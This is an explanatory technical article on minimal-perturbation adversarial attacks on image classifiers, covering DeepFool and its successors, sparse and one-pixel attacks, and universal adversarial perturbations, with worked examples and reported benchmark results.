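# DeepFool, universal adversarial perturbations and other minimal-perturbation attacks on image classifiers

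## The smallest change that alters a label, and how DeepFool estimates it

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "whale" or "turtle". Very small changes to the pixels can switch that label, even when a person sees no difference between the two images. Minimal-perturbation attacks are algorithms that look for the smallest change that switches the label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced the best-known one, which estimates the distance from an image to the nearest image with a different label. Some related attacks limit the number of pixels that change, and others compute universal perturbations, which are single patterns that switch the labels of most images. Researchers use these attacks to measure how stable a classifier is and to study the shape of the regions of image space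 it assigns to each label.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered the phenomenon in 2013. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, liken the altered images, which the field calls adversarial examples, to optical illusions that an algorithm produces. Szegedy's group found them by solving a series of optimisation problems for every image, which was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy soon proposed a one-step shortcut, the fast gradient sign method:

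r = ε · sign(∇J(x))

Here J is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and ∇J(x) lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. The method changes every pixel value by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. In the best-known example, the network GoogLeNet labels a photograph of a panda correctly, but after one such step labels it a gibbon with high confidence. The method is fast, but the user has to choose ε, and success at one ε doesn't rule out that a much smaller change would have been enough.

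### Scores, boundaries and norms

A classifier receives an image as a vector x of pixel values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. The network uses them to compute a score, or logit, for each class, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. The gradient of a score is the vector of its rates of change with respect to each pixel value. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs at which they tie for the highest score.

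A perturbation r is a vector of pixel changes that an attack adds to the image, and a norm measures its size. Four norms are common. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed values, the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. For example, the perturbation (−2.4, −3.2) has an ℓ0 norm of 2, an ℓ1 norm of 5.6, an ℓ2 norm of 4 and an ℓ∞ norm of 3.2.

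The minimal perturbation of an image, in a given norm, solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x)

The length of the smallest change that alters an image's label is the boundary distance. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) contrasts minimum-norm attacks, which search for this smallest change, with fixed-budget attacks, which search for the perturbation that causes the largest error within a given maximum size ε. The fast gradient sign method is a fixed-budget attack. A fixed-budget attack shows only whether an image survives at the chosen ε, whereas a minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image, from which one can calculate the share of images that survive at any ε.

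DeepFool is a white-box, untargeted attack. A white-box attack uses the model's gradients, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs. An untargeted attack succeeds if the label changes at all, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen wrong label. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes. A perturbation computed for one model transfers if it also works on another.

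### The linear case

For a linear classifier the minimal perturbation has an exact formula. Take two classes and a single score f(x) = w·x + b, positive for one class and negative for the other. The decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. Adding r changes the score by w·r, so r reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |w·r| is at most ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, and so r must have a length of at least |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. Only a perturbation along w, the normal vector of the boundary, attains that length:

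r* = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

Let f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and start at the point (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and the weight vector w = (3, 4) has length 5, so the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is 20/5 = 4. The perturbation is −(20/25)·(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which moves the point to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero.

The distance changes with the norm used to measure it. Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, gives the norm of w that belongs in the denominator. For ℓ∞ the denominator is the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 20/7, or about 2.86, and both coordinates fall by that amount. For ℓ1 it is the largest absolute weight, 4, so the distance is 5, and the smallest change lowers x₂ from 4 to −1 and leaves x₁ alone.

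With more than two classes, each rival class k has its own boundary with the current class c, and the distance to it is

|f_k(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖w_k − w_c‖₂

that is, the score gap divided by the norm of the difference between the two gradients. The smallest of these values is the boundary distance. The runner-up, the class with the second-highest score, need not supply it. Suppose the runner-up trails by 1 and the gradient difference has norm 1. Its boundary lies at distance 1. Another class trails by 2, but there the gradient difference has norm 4, so its boundary lies at distance 0.5 and the shortest way out leads to that class.

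### The algorithm

Neural networks are not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates each score well. DeepFool applies the linear formula to that approximation, moves, and approximates afresh:

1. At the current point, compute the scores of all classes and their gradients.
2. For every class other than the original one, divide the score gap by the norm of the gradient difference.
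3. Take the class with the smallest result and move the current point straight onto its linearised boundary.
4. If the label has not changed, return to step 1 from the new point.
5. Add up the moves and multiply the total by 1.02.

DeepFool adds the extra 2% because the moves often converge on the boundary without crossing it. For ℓ∞ or another norm, only the formulas in steps 2 and 3 change. The first step takes most of the computation. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) points out that DeepFool needs the gradient of every class score rather than a single loss gradient, so the work grows with the number of classes.

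In the two-class case, DeepFool is a version of Newton's method, which looks for a root of a function by replacing the function with its tangent, solving for the tangent's zero and repeating. With thousands of pixels and a single equation f(x) = 0, there are infinitely many solutions, and each DeepFool step makes the shortest move to a zero of the tangent approximation. Newton's method is good at finding a root quickly, but nothing in it favors the root nearest to the starting point.

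A small curved example shows the difference. Let f(x) = x₁x₂ − 1 and start at (2, 1), where the score is 1 and the gradient is (1, 2). The first step is (−0.2, −0.4), and the second, calculated with the gradient at the new point, is about (−0.013, −0.04). The score is now 0.0005, which is still just positive, so the final 2% is needed to cross the boundary. Together the two steps have length 0.489, but the closest point on the curve is 0.483 away, in a slightly different direction. Each step was the shortest from its own starting point, but the second did not start at the original image. With several classes, the greedy choice in step 3 can also lead towards a boundary that bends away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm is not guaranteed to reach the optimum, and reported that its perturbations were very small in practice.

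### The first experiments

The DeepFool paper tests the method on six networks: two for MNIST (handwritten digits), two for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and two for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). For each image, it divides the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation by the ℓ2 norm of the image, then averages the ratios.

| Network | DeepFool | Szegedy et al. | Fast gradient sign |
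|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11% | 12% | 39% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 12% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 3.9% | 13% |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27% | not run | 3.5% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% | not run | 4.7% |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. On the ImageNet networks, a perturbation several hundred times smaller than the image was enough on average.

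DeepFool's advantage over fast gradient sign is partly due to how the researchers set up the comparison. They ran fast gradient sign with one ε per network, the smallest at which the network misclassified 90% of the images, so an image close to a boundary received far more change than it needed. Fast gradient sign also changes all pixels equally, which suits ℓ∞ better than ℓ2. When the researchers measured perturbations in ℓ∞ on the four smaller networks, DeepFool's advantage shrank to a factor of two or three. The older optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues is a better comparison. DeepFool's perturbations were only a little smaller than that method's, but DeepFool ran at least thirty times faster.

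The same paper tested DeepFool for adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed images so that it resists perturbations. The researchers trained each of the four smaller networks for five more passes over the data, using only perturbed images. With DeepFool's images, the average perturbation needed to change a label rose by about 50% on the MNIST networks and about 40% on Network in Network. Test error also fell slightly, from 22.6% to 20.0% on the CIFAR-10 LeNet. Training on images from fast gradient sign raised the test error of all four networks, in one case from 11.5% to 21.2%, and could also lower robustness. The researchers suggested that these perturbations were too large, since a "1" altered enough looks like a "7", and a network should not learn to call it a "1". To test this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by two and by three before training, and robustness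 dropped.

The robustness figures, unlike the accuracy figures, need independent confirmation because the paper used DeepFool both to generate the training images and to measure robustness. Training a network on one attack's images can make it harder for that attack to fool without making it harder to fool in general, for example if the network's gradients stop pointing towards the nearest boundary. The paper showed that measuring robustness with fast gradient sign exaggerated the benefit of training on fast gradient sign images, but it did not use an independent attack to check whether DeepFool had the same problem.

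### How much smaller the true distance is

Later attacks find much smaller perturbations than DeepFool does. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023), co-written by one of DeepFool's inventors, examined why. A minimal perturbation must end on the boundary and be perpendicular to it there. On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations still changed the label after being shrunk by nearly 10%, so they had gone past the boundary. Their direction was a bigger problem. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point should be 1, but it was 0.89 for the small LeNet and 0.14, close to a right angle, for the deeper ResNet-18. DeepFool may have looked so accurate in 2015 because its perturbations were nearly minimal on the kinds of networks it was first tested on.

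SuperDeepFool adds one step after DeepFool crosses the boundary. It computes the gradient at that point and projects the total perturbation from the original image onto it. If the projection returns the image to its original label, DeepFool runs again. In the curved example above, a single projection shortens the perturbation from 0.489 to 0.484, and the minimum is 0.483.

Two earlier attacks address the same fault differently. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) wrote that DeepFool "has no incentive" to stay near the original image. Their attack, FAB, linearises the boundary as DeepFool does, but projects both the current point and the original image onto it and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. Whenever FAB crosses the boundary, it steps a tenth of the way back towards the original before continuing.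 Pintor (2021) presented the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. FMN uses an adjustable limit on the perturbation's size and covers all four norms. *HO-FMN* (2024), a paper on tuning FMN's settings, describes two alternating steps, one that tightens the limit while the image remains misclassified and another that pushes the perturbation towards a wrong label within the limit.

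Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared these attacks. The table gives median ℓ2 norms, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the number of gradient computations per image on the standard ImageNet network. ALMA is another optimisation-based attack, and Carlini–Wagner is a widely used one from 2017.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 after adversarial training | Gradients |
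|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.36 | 23 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.17 | 82,667 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 900 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 37 |

DeepFool's estimates are about three times too long on the two standard networks and 1.7 times too long on the adversarially trained one. The unevenness matters more than the size of the error because it distorts comparisons between models. DeepFool's figures suggest that adversarial training moved the boundary of ResNet-50 about four times farther away, while SuperDeepFool's suggest nearly nine times. The distortion can also go the other way. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, DeepFool's median was 5.31 and ALMA's was 1.26, so DeepFool made the network look four times more robust than it was. The fine-tuning experiment of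 2015 could not have detected this kind of error.

*AttackBench* confirms this on a larger scale. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the model. For each image they kept the smallest perturbation that any attack found, then scored each attack by how closely its results matched this collective best over all perturbation sizes. A perfect score is 100%. On CIFAR-10, two DeepFool implementations were among the five worst in ℓ2, and the better of them scored about 41%. DeepFool was also among the five worst in ℓ∞, with about 47%. The best attacks scored about 93% in ℓ2 and 98% in ℓ∞. DeepFool's low scores are partly excusable, because four of the five CIFAR-10 models had defences and it stopped after using only about a quarter of its budget in ℓ2. But speed alone does not justify them, since SuperDeepFool finds smaller perturbations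 with a few dozen gradients.

DeepFool is still used to measure robustness. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses the length of DeepFool's perturbation, after at most 100 iterations, as the worst-case robustness of an image. It applies the same procedure to adversarially trained models and to models that filter or compress their input. Because of the uneven errors described above, differences between such models need to be checked with a second attack.

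### Why every attack gives an upper bound

The length of any perturbation that changes the label is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because a shorter one may exist. An attack that stops early or gets stuck therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is, never less. In the *SuperDeepFool* tests, cutting the number of iterations from 1,000 to 100 on the same robust MNIST network made ALMA's median perturbation four times longer and lowered FMN's fooling rate from 89% to 68%.

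Gradient-based attacks can also fail completely. In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) used the fast gradient sign method to find upper bounds on distances to the decision boundary. In networks trained for a very long time, many points far from the boundary had gradients so small that the computer rounded them to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. They advise using a different attack in those regions.

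Researchers can compute the exact size of the smallest label-changing perturbation only for small networks. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that deciding whether any perturbation within a given size changes the label is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind. No known method is therefore efficient in the worst case. They also computed the exact minimum for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and compared it with the smallest perturbation found by a pool of seven attacks. The pool overestimated the minimum by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average. This result is encouraging for pools of attacks, but nobody can repeat the check on a full-size ImageNet model.

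The usual remedy now is to combine several attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) chose combinations from seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and ALMA but not DeepFool, and divided a fixed number of passes among the attacks in each combination. Their estimates became tighter as the number of passes per image rose from 4,000 to 12,000. They compared the largest combination with AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks used for the leading robustness leaderboard, on 13 defended models not used in the selection. The combination came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known distances on all 13 models in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞.

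They also found that the ranking of defended models depends heavily on the perturbation size used to compare them. When they varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five places. This is a practical reason to measure the smallest perturbation that changes a label, rather than how often models withstand attacks at a single budget, provided the attack used to estimate that perturbation is strong.

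## Attacks that change few pixels

An attack that minimises the ℓ0 norm can change a few pixels by any amount, even from black to white. It has to choose which pixels to change as well as how to change them. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.3 billion pairs of pixels and 21 trillion sets of three. Finding the smallest set that switches the label is NP-hard, so practical attacks look for a small set that may not be the smallest.

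Some papers count the pixels an attack changes, and others count the colour values, of which each pixel has three. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sparse-RS* that the two kinds of result are not directly comparable.

The valid range of pixel values makes little difference to ℓ2 attacks but seriously constrains attacks that change few pixels. In the linear example above, the smallest ℓ1 change lowered x₂ from 4 to −1. If values can't go below zero, x₂ can only fall to 0, which leaves the score at 4, so x₁ has to change too. The same thing happens with images. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) ran an ℓ1 version of DeepFool on the ImageNet network VGG-16 and fooled it on almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average. When they clipped the new values to the valid range, the fooling rate fell to 13%.

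A change with a small ℓ0 norm can still be easy to notice. Croce and colleagues write that sparse perturbations are visible, although they leave the content of the image intact. In the examples of Modas and colleagues, one altered pixel is easy to overlook, but the noise becomes obvious as more pixels change. Limiting the change to each value made the noise less visible. On 100 ImageNet images, their attack needed hardly more pixels with a limit of about 25 on a scale of 255 than with no limit. Visibility therefore depends heavily on the size of each change, which the ℓ0 norm does not measure.

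### The saliency map attack

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted white-box attack. It first computes the derivative of every class score with respect to every pixel. For ten digits and 784 pixels, these derivatives form a Jacobian matrix of 7,840 numbers. The attack uses scores rather than probabilities because normalising them into probabilities makes the derivatives extreme.

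The attack then reduces the table to two numbers per pixel. Let a be the derivative of the target class's score and b the sum of the derivatives of all the other scores. Brightening a pixel helps if a is positive and b is negative, so the attack rejects all other pixels and ranks the rest by a·|b|. Few pixels pass this test alone, so the attack applies it to pairs, adding up the two values of a and the two values of b. Here are four invented pixels:

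| Pixel | a | b | Value alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 1 | rejected |
| Q | −1 | −6 | rejected |
| R | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| S | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The attack picks P and Q, although each fails the test alone and R is the best single pixel. Together, P and Q have a = 3 and b = −5, which gives a score of 15. R and S together score 12, and the other pairs score 8 or less.

The attack sets both pixels to full brightness, removes them from the search, recomputes the derivatives and picks another pair. It stops when the network assigns the target label, when no pixels remain or when it reaches a set limit. The search never reverses a choice, so it may change more pixels than necessary. The sum b is also an unreliable guide, since it can fall while the strongest rival's score rises.

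Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a LeNet network for MNIST digits, allowing it to change at most 14.5% of the pixels, or 56 pairs. They tried to turn each of 30,000 images into each of the nine other digits and succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts. The average successful attack changed 4.02% of the pixels, or 32 of 784, and took less than a second. A 1 was the hardest digit to produce, probably because brightening pixels can't erase the strokes of another digit. When the attack darkened pixels instead, it succeeded in only 64.7% of attempts.

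The researchers also showed digits to 349 people recruited online and asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. Participants correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those in which the attack had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% of those in which it had changed more. The researchers concluded that people cannot perceive the perturbations, but their questions tested whether the digits were still legible, not whether the images looked altered. Su, Vargas and Sakurai wrote in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that changes to about 4% of the pixels can be obvious to the human eye.

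The search over pairs makes the attack impractical on large images. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, but a 224 by 224 colour photograph has 11 billion pairs of colour values, and the attack searches them again in every round. Modas and colleagues left it out of their ImageNet tests for this reason. Croce and colleagues built a variant that needs less computation because it ranks single pixels by the gradient of the loss. When it changed 50 pixels, VGG and ResNet-50 misclassified 42.6% and 39.6% of ImageNet images respectively, including those they got wrong without any attack. Other attacks on the same networks did far better with 50 pixels.

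### The one-pixel attack

Su and colleagues asked how often a single pixel is enough. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, each of which can take 16.8 million colours, so trying all 17 billion possibilities is not practical. They used differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of candidates without gradients. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the two coordinates of a pixel and its new red, green and blue values. The targeted version works as follows:

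1. Draw 400 candidates at random.
2. For each candidate, create a rival from three randomly chosen candidates u, v and w, using the formula u + 0.5·(v − w).
3. Apply the candidate and its rival to the image separately, and keep the one that gives the target class the higher probability.
4. Repeat for up to 100 generations, stopping early if the target's probability exceeds 50%.

Suppose u = (10, 12, 200, 50, 50), v = (20, 8, 100, 255, 0) and w = (16, 12, 160, 155, 40). Half the difference between v and w is (2, −2, −30, 50, −20). Adding this to u gives the rival candidate (12, 10, 170, 100, 30), a nearby pixel with a different colour. (The formula in the paper has a plus sign between v and w, apparently a misprint, since differential evolution uses the difference.) The steps are large at first because the candidates are far apart. As the candidates gather around a promising pixel, the steps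 shrink and the search becomes finer.

This black-box attack needs an average of 12,400 to 25,600 model evaluations per success, depending on the network. The table gives untargeted success rates on CIFAR-10. The Kaggle set is a version of the test data from a machine-learning competition.

| Network | Kaggle set, random pixel changes | Kaggle set, one-pixel attack | Original test set, one-pixel attack |
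|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 49.70% | 68.71% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 41.72% | 72.85% | 35.20% |
| VGG-16 | 15.57% | 63.53% | 31.40% |

The attack's best-known figure, 68.36%, is the average of its three Kaggle results. On ImageNet, the attack fooled the older network AlexNet on 16.04% of images. Both figures come from the abstract of one version of the paper, and other versions give different numbers.

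The two CIFAR-10 experiments differ in several ways. On the Kaggle set, the researchers ran nine targeted attacks per image, one for each wrong class, and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. This explains little of the gap, because the same counting method still gave rates of only 22.67% to 32.00% on the original set. The Kaggle experiment also included images that the networks had already misclassified, and treated the predicted label as the true one. The networks' reported error rates were 12% to 15%, so even if the attack succeeded on every misclassified image, its success rate on the rest would still be 57% to 69%.

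Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the images. The Kaggle set includes rotated, blurred and clipped pictures and some with stray bad pixels. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks are less confident on such images, which makes the attack easier. They also modified two of the networks slightly between the experiments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the images. The lower figures are the better guide for ordinary photographs.

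The ImageNet figure is rough because it comes from only 150 images, so sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way. The researchers also kept the same search settings for images with 50 times as many pixels, and a longer search might have succeeded more often.

On the original CIFAR-10 test set, the one-pixel attack failed on most correctly classified images, and the networks' average confidence in the wrong label was between 54% and 60%. These results don't support the claim in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) that changing one pixel can "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification".

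### Why a few pixels can be enough

One proposed explanation for one-pixel attacks is that the change spreads as it passes through the network. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, compared a ResNet's activations before and after a one-pixel change, layer by layer, and called the resulting pictures propagation maps. In a successful attack, the difference started at one spot and grew until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. But the difference often spread just as far in failed attacks. In one case it was strong throughout the network, yet confidence in the correct label fell only from 100% to 99%. The averages over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks were also nearly indistinguishable. Spreading therefore explains how one pixel can affect the output, but not why only some changes switch the label.

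Their second experiment tested whether the exact position matters. They took each successful change and applied the same change to a neighbouring pixel, or to a random one:

| Network | Success of original attack | Same change, neighbouring pixel | Same change, random pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 59% | 33.1% | 4.9% |
| ResNet | 33% | 31.3% | 3.1% |

The last two columns are shares of the successful attacks. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak point is a receptive field, the patch of the image that feeds one unit of the network, rather than a single pixel. The experiment shows that vulnerable pixels cluster, but about two-thirds of the changes stopped working when moved by one pixel, so position within the patch still matters.

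In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019), Shamir, Safran and colleagues offer a geometric argument about piecewise linear networks, which divide the input space into regions and are linear within each. If a network has m classes and all but any m input values are held fixed, then within one region an m-by-m matrix converts changes in those m values into changes in the m scores. If the matrix has an inverse, one can solve for the input change that produces any desired change in the scores. For example, if changing two inputs by p and q changes two scores by 2p + q and p − q, then p = 1 and q = −3 lowers the first score by 1 and raises the second by 4.

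In the argument, the scores then move step by step towards those of an image from the target class, with a new matrix in each region. Every step changes the same m inputs, so the ℓ0 norm stays at m however long the path is. One extra input helps when the path gets stuck at the border between two regions. For ten digits, 11 pixels should therefore be enough. In a test on a small MNIST network, Shamir and colleagues found a set of 11 pixels that could turn a 7 into any other digit, and found no solution with 10.

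The argument's weakness is that it allows input values of any size, and the clipping experiment above shows how much that matters. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) also reports tests of three ten-class networks trained to resist sparse attacks. They still classified 58.9% to 78.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after attacks on 20 pixels, or 60 colour values. If the prediction held for valid images, changing 11 values would have been enough to change all of those labels. Attacks can miss solutions, but these failed on more than half the images.

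A one-pixel change can be large in other norms, which makes the attack's success less surprising. In the experiments of Su and colleagues on the Kaggle set, each colour value of the chosen pixel changed by an average of 123 to 145 on a scale of 255, which is an ℓ2 norm of at least 0.8 with values scaled from 0 to 1. SuperDeepFool's median ℓ2 norm on a CIFAR-10 network was 0.09. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but a one-pixel change is several times larger than the smallest change that alters the label. It works when the pixel has enough influence on the scores, even though its direction is far from the best one.

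### Sparse attacks on larger and newer networks

SparseFool made sparse attacks practical on ImageNet by treating the decision boundary near an image as flat. It runs DeepFool to find a point on the boundary and computes the normal vector there. It then changes the colour value with the largest weight in that vector, as far as needed or as far as the valid range allows, and continues with the next largest until it reaches the flat approximation of the boundary. If the label hasn't changed, it repeats the process from the new point. Modas and colleagues fooled four ImageNet networks on every image by changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels, which took 5 to 10 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, SparseFool needed about 11 to 13 pixels, while the one-pixel attack, with its pixel limit raised until it succeeded, needed about two but ran hundreds of times more slowly.

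Sparse-RS, a black-box attack, starts with a fixed number of random pixels in extreme colours. At each step it replaces some of them and keeps the new set only if this reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. With 50 pixels, 0.1% of the image, it raised the error of VGG and ResNet-50 on ImageNet to 98.2% and 95.8%. The best white-box attack that Croce and colleagues tested at 50 pixels reached 87.0% and 81.2%.

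Surprisingly, random search beat attacks with access to gradients. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) explains this by the size of the change. A gradient predicts the effect of small changes, but a full pixel change is large, so curvature can make the prediction inaccurate. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 models and −0.21 to 0.04 on ImageNet models. The paper's own attack, GRS, uses gradients to choose candidate pixels and colours but keeps a change only if the measured loss improves. The usual benchmark, sparse-AutoAttack, combines Sparse-RS with two gradient-based attacks. GRS came within one percentage point of that combination or beat it in 17 of 18 settings, with less than half the maximum computation.

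*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) makes the ℓ0 norm suitable for gradient-based optimisation by replacing the count of changed values with the sum of r²/(r² + 0.001) over all changes r. A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, while a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. The attack also resets changes below a threshold to zero, raising the threshold while the image is misclassified and lowering it otherwise. On ImageNet, the median number of colour values changed was 5 for a standard ResNet-18 and 23 for an adversarially trained vision transformer, but only 3 for another adversarially trained model. These medians are a poor way to compare models, because an image that the model already misclassifies counts as zero.

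Which attack is strongest depends on the test. In tests that counted changed colour values and allowed 1,000 steps, Cinà and colleagues found that σ-zero outperformed Sparse-RS and the gradient-based attacks in 17 of 18 comparisons. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counted changed pixels instead, and found that σ-zero and another attack failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many CIFAR-10 images as sparse-AutoAttack, whose component attacks ran for 10,000 steps.

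There is still little evidence on transformers, especially for single-pixel attacks. Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of one-pixel attacks and found almost none on transformers. They caution that this gap is not evidence that transformers are more or less robust. The evidence is clearer for attacks that change 50 pixels. On XCiT, an ImageNet transformer, the better of the two gradient-based attacks in sparse-AutoAttack left 30.5% of images correctly classified, and Sparse-RS left 40.3%. Transformers are therefore vulnerable to sparse attacks that use their own gradients or outputs.

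Perturbations are much less effective against networks other than the one they were computed for. In *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Song and Jung (2026) computed sparse perturbations for ResNet-50 that changed 10% to 13% of the pixels, or thousands per image. The conventional attacks fooled ResNet-50 almost every time, but their average fooling rates were at most 20.27% on five other convolutional networks and 6.93% on five transformers. Training a separate network to generate the perturbations, and using the paper's new method to control the number of changed pixels, raised the best averages to 42.09% and 13.45%.

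## One perturbation that works on most images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed faint patterns that each change a network's labels for most photographs, including photographs not used to compute them. An attacker who has such a pattern can fool the network on most new images by adding the pattern to them, without further access to the network.

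### Two conditions

A universal perturbation v satisfies two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ ≤ ξ
2. P(label(x + v) ≠ label(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits the size of v in a chosen norm. In the second, P is the probability over images x drawn at random from some population, such as natural photographs, and 1 − δ is the fooling rate the attacker wants. For example, if ξ = 10 in the ℓ∞ norm and δ = 0.2, v may change no pixel value by more than 10 and must change the labels of at least 80% of images.

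A universal perturbation has to work across many images and can be any length within a set limit, whereas a minimal perturbation is the shortest one that works on a single image. Universality also differs from transfer, which means that a perturbation made for one model works on others.

The fooling rate differs from the error rate because it counts every changed label. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that it rises even when a perturbation corrects a mistake. Suppose a network labels 70 of 100 images correctly and a perturbation changes 80 labels, 65 of which were correct. If 3 of the other 15 changed labels are now correct, the fooling rate is 80%, but only 8 images have correct labels, so the error rate is 92%.

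### Building the pattern image by image

The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of sample images:

1. Add v to the next image. If this already changes the label, move on to the image after it.
2. Otherwise, run DeepFool from the perturbed image to find a short extra step that changes the label, and add that step to v.
3. If v now exceeds the size limit, replace it with the nearest vector within the limit. In ℓ2 this means shortening v, and in ℓ∞ it means cutting each value back to at most ξ.
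4. After a full pass, measure the fooling rate on the sample images. Stop if it is high enough, and otherwise start another pass.

An update that changes one image's label can undo the change for another, and so can the cut in step 3. The algorithm therefore needs several passes and is not guaranteed to reach the target.

The perturbation depends on the order of the images and is usually longer than necessary. Take two images with two pixel values each, and a perturbation (v₁, v₂) added to both. The first image changes its label once v₁ reaches 3, and the second once 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂ reaches 3. If the algorithm starts with the first image, it adds (3, 0). This brings 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂ to 1.8, so the algorithm adds (0.72, 0.96), the shortest step that supplies the missing 1.2, and ends at (3.72, 0.96). In the opposite order it ends at (3, 2.4). Both results have length 3.84, but (3, 1.5) also changes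 both labels and has length 3.35. The algorithm doesn't find this shorter vector because it stops as soon as enough labels have changed.

The same thing happens with real images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled their sample images five ways and got five different perturbations for GoogLeNet. The patterns looked similar, but the cosine of the angle between any two was at most 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular.

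### Results on ImageNet

The researchers computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested it on 50,000 others. They limited the perturbation's norm to 2,000 in ℓ2 or 10 in ℓ∞, with pixel values from 0 to 255. The table gives the fooling rates on the test images.

| Network | ℓ2 limit 2,000 | ℓ∞ limit 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
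| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

These rates were never more than 2.4 percentage points below those on the sample images, so the perturbations did not depend on the particular images used to compute them. A perturbation computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 images, which can cover at most half of the thousand classes, still fooled the network on more than 30% of the test images.

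Each ℓ∞ perturbation also fooled the other five networks, with fooling rates from 39.2% to 74.0% across all pairs. The highest rates were between similar networks, such as CaffeNet and VGG-F or VGG-16 and VGG-19. Transfer was asymmetric: the VGG-16 perturbation fooled GoogLeNet on 56.5% of images, while GoogLeNet's fooled VGG-16 on 39.2%. The VGG-19 perturbation was the best choice against an unknown network, with a rate above 53% on every network tested.

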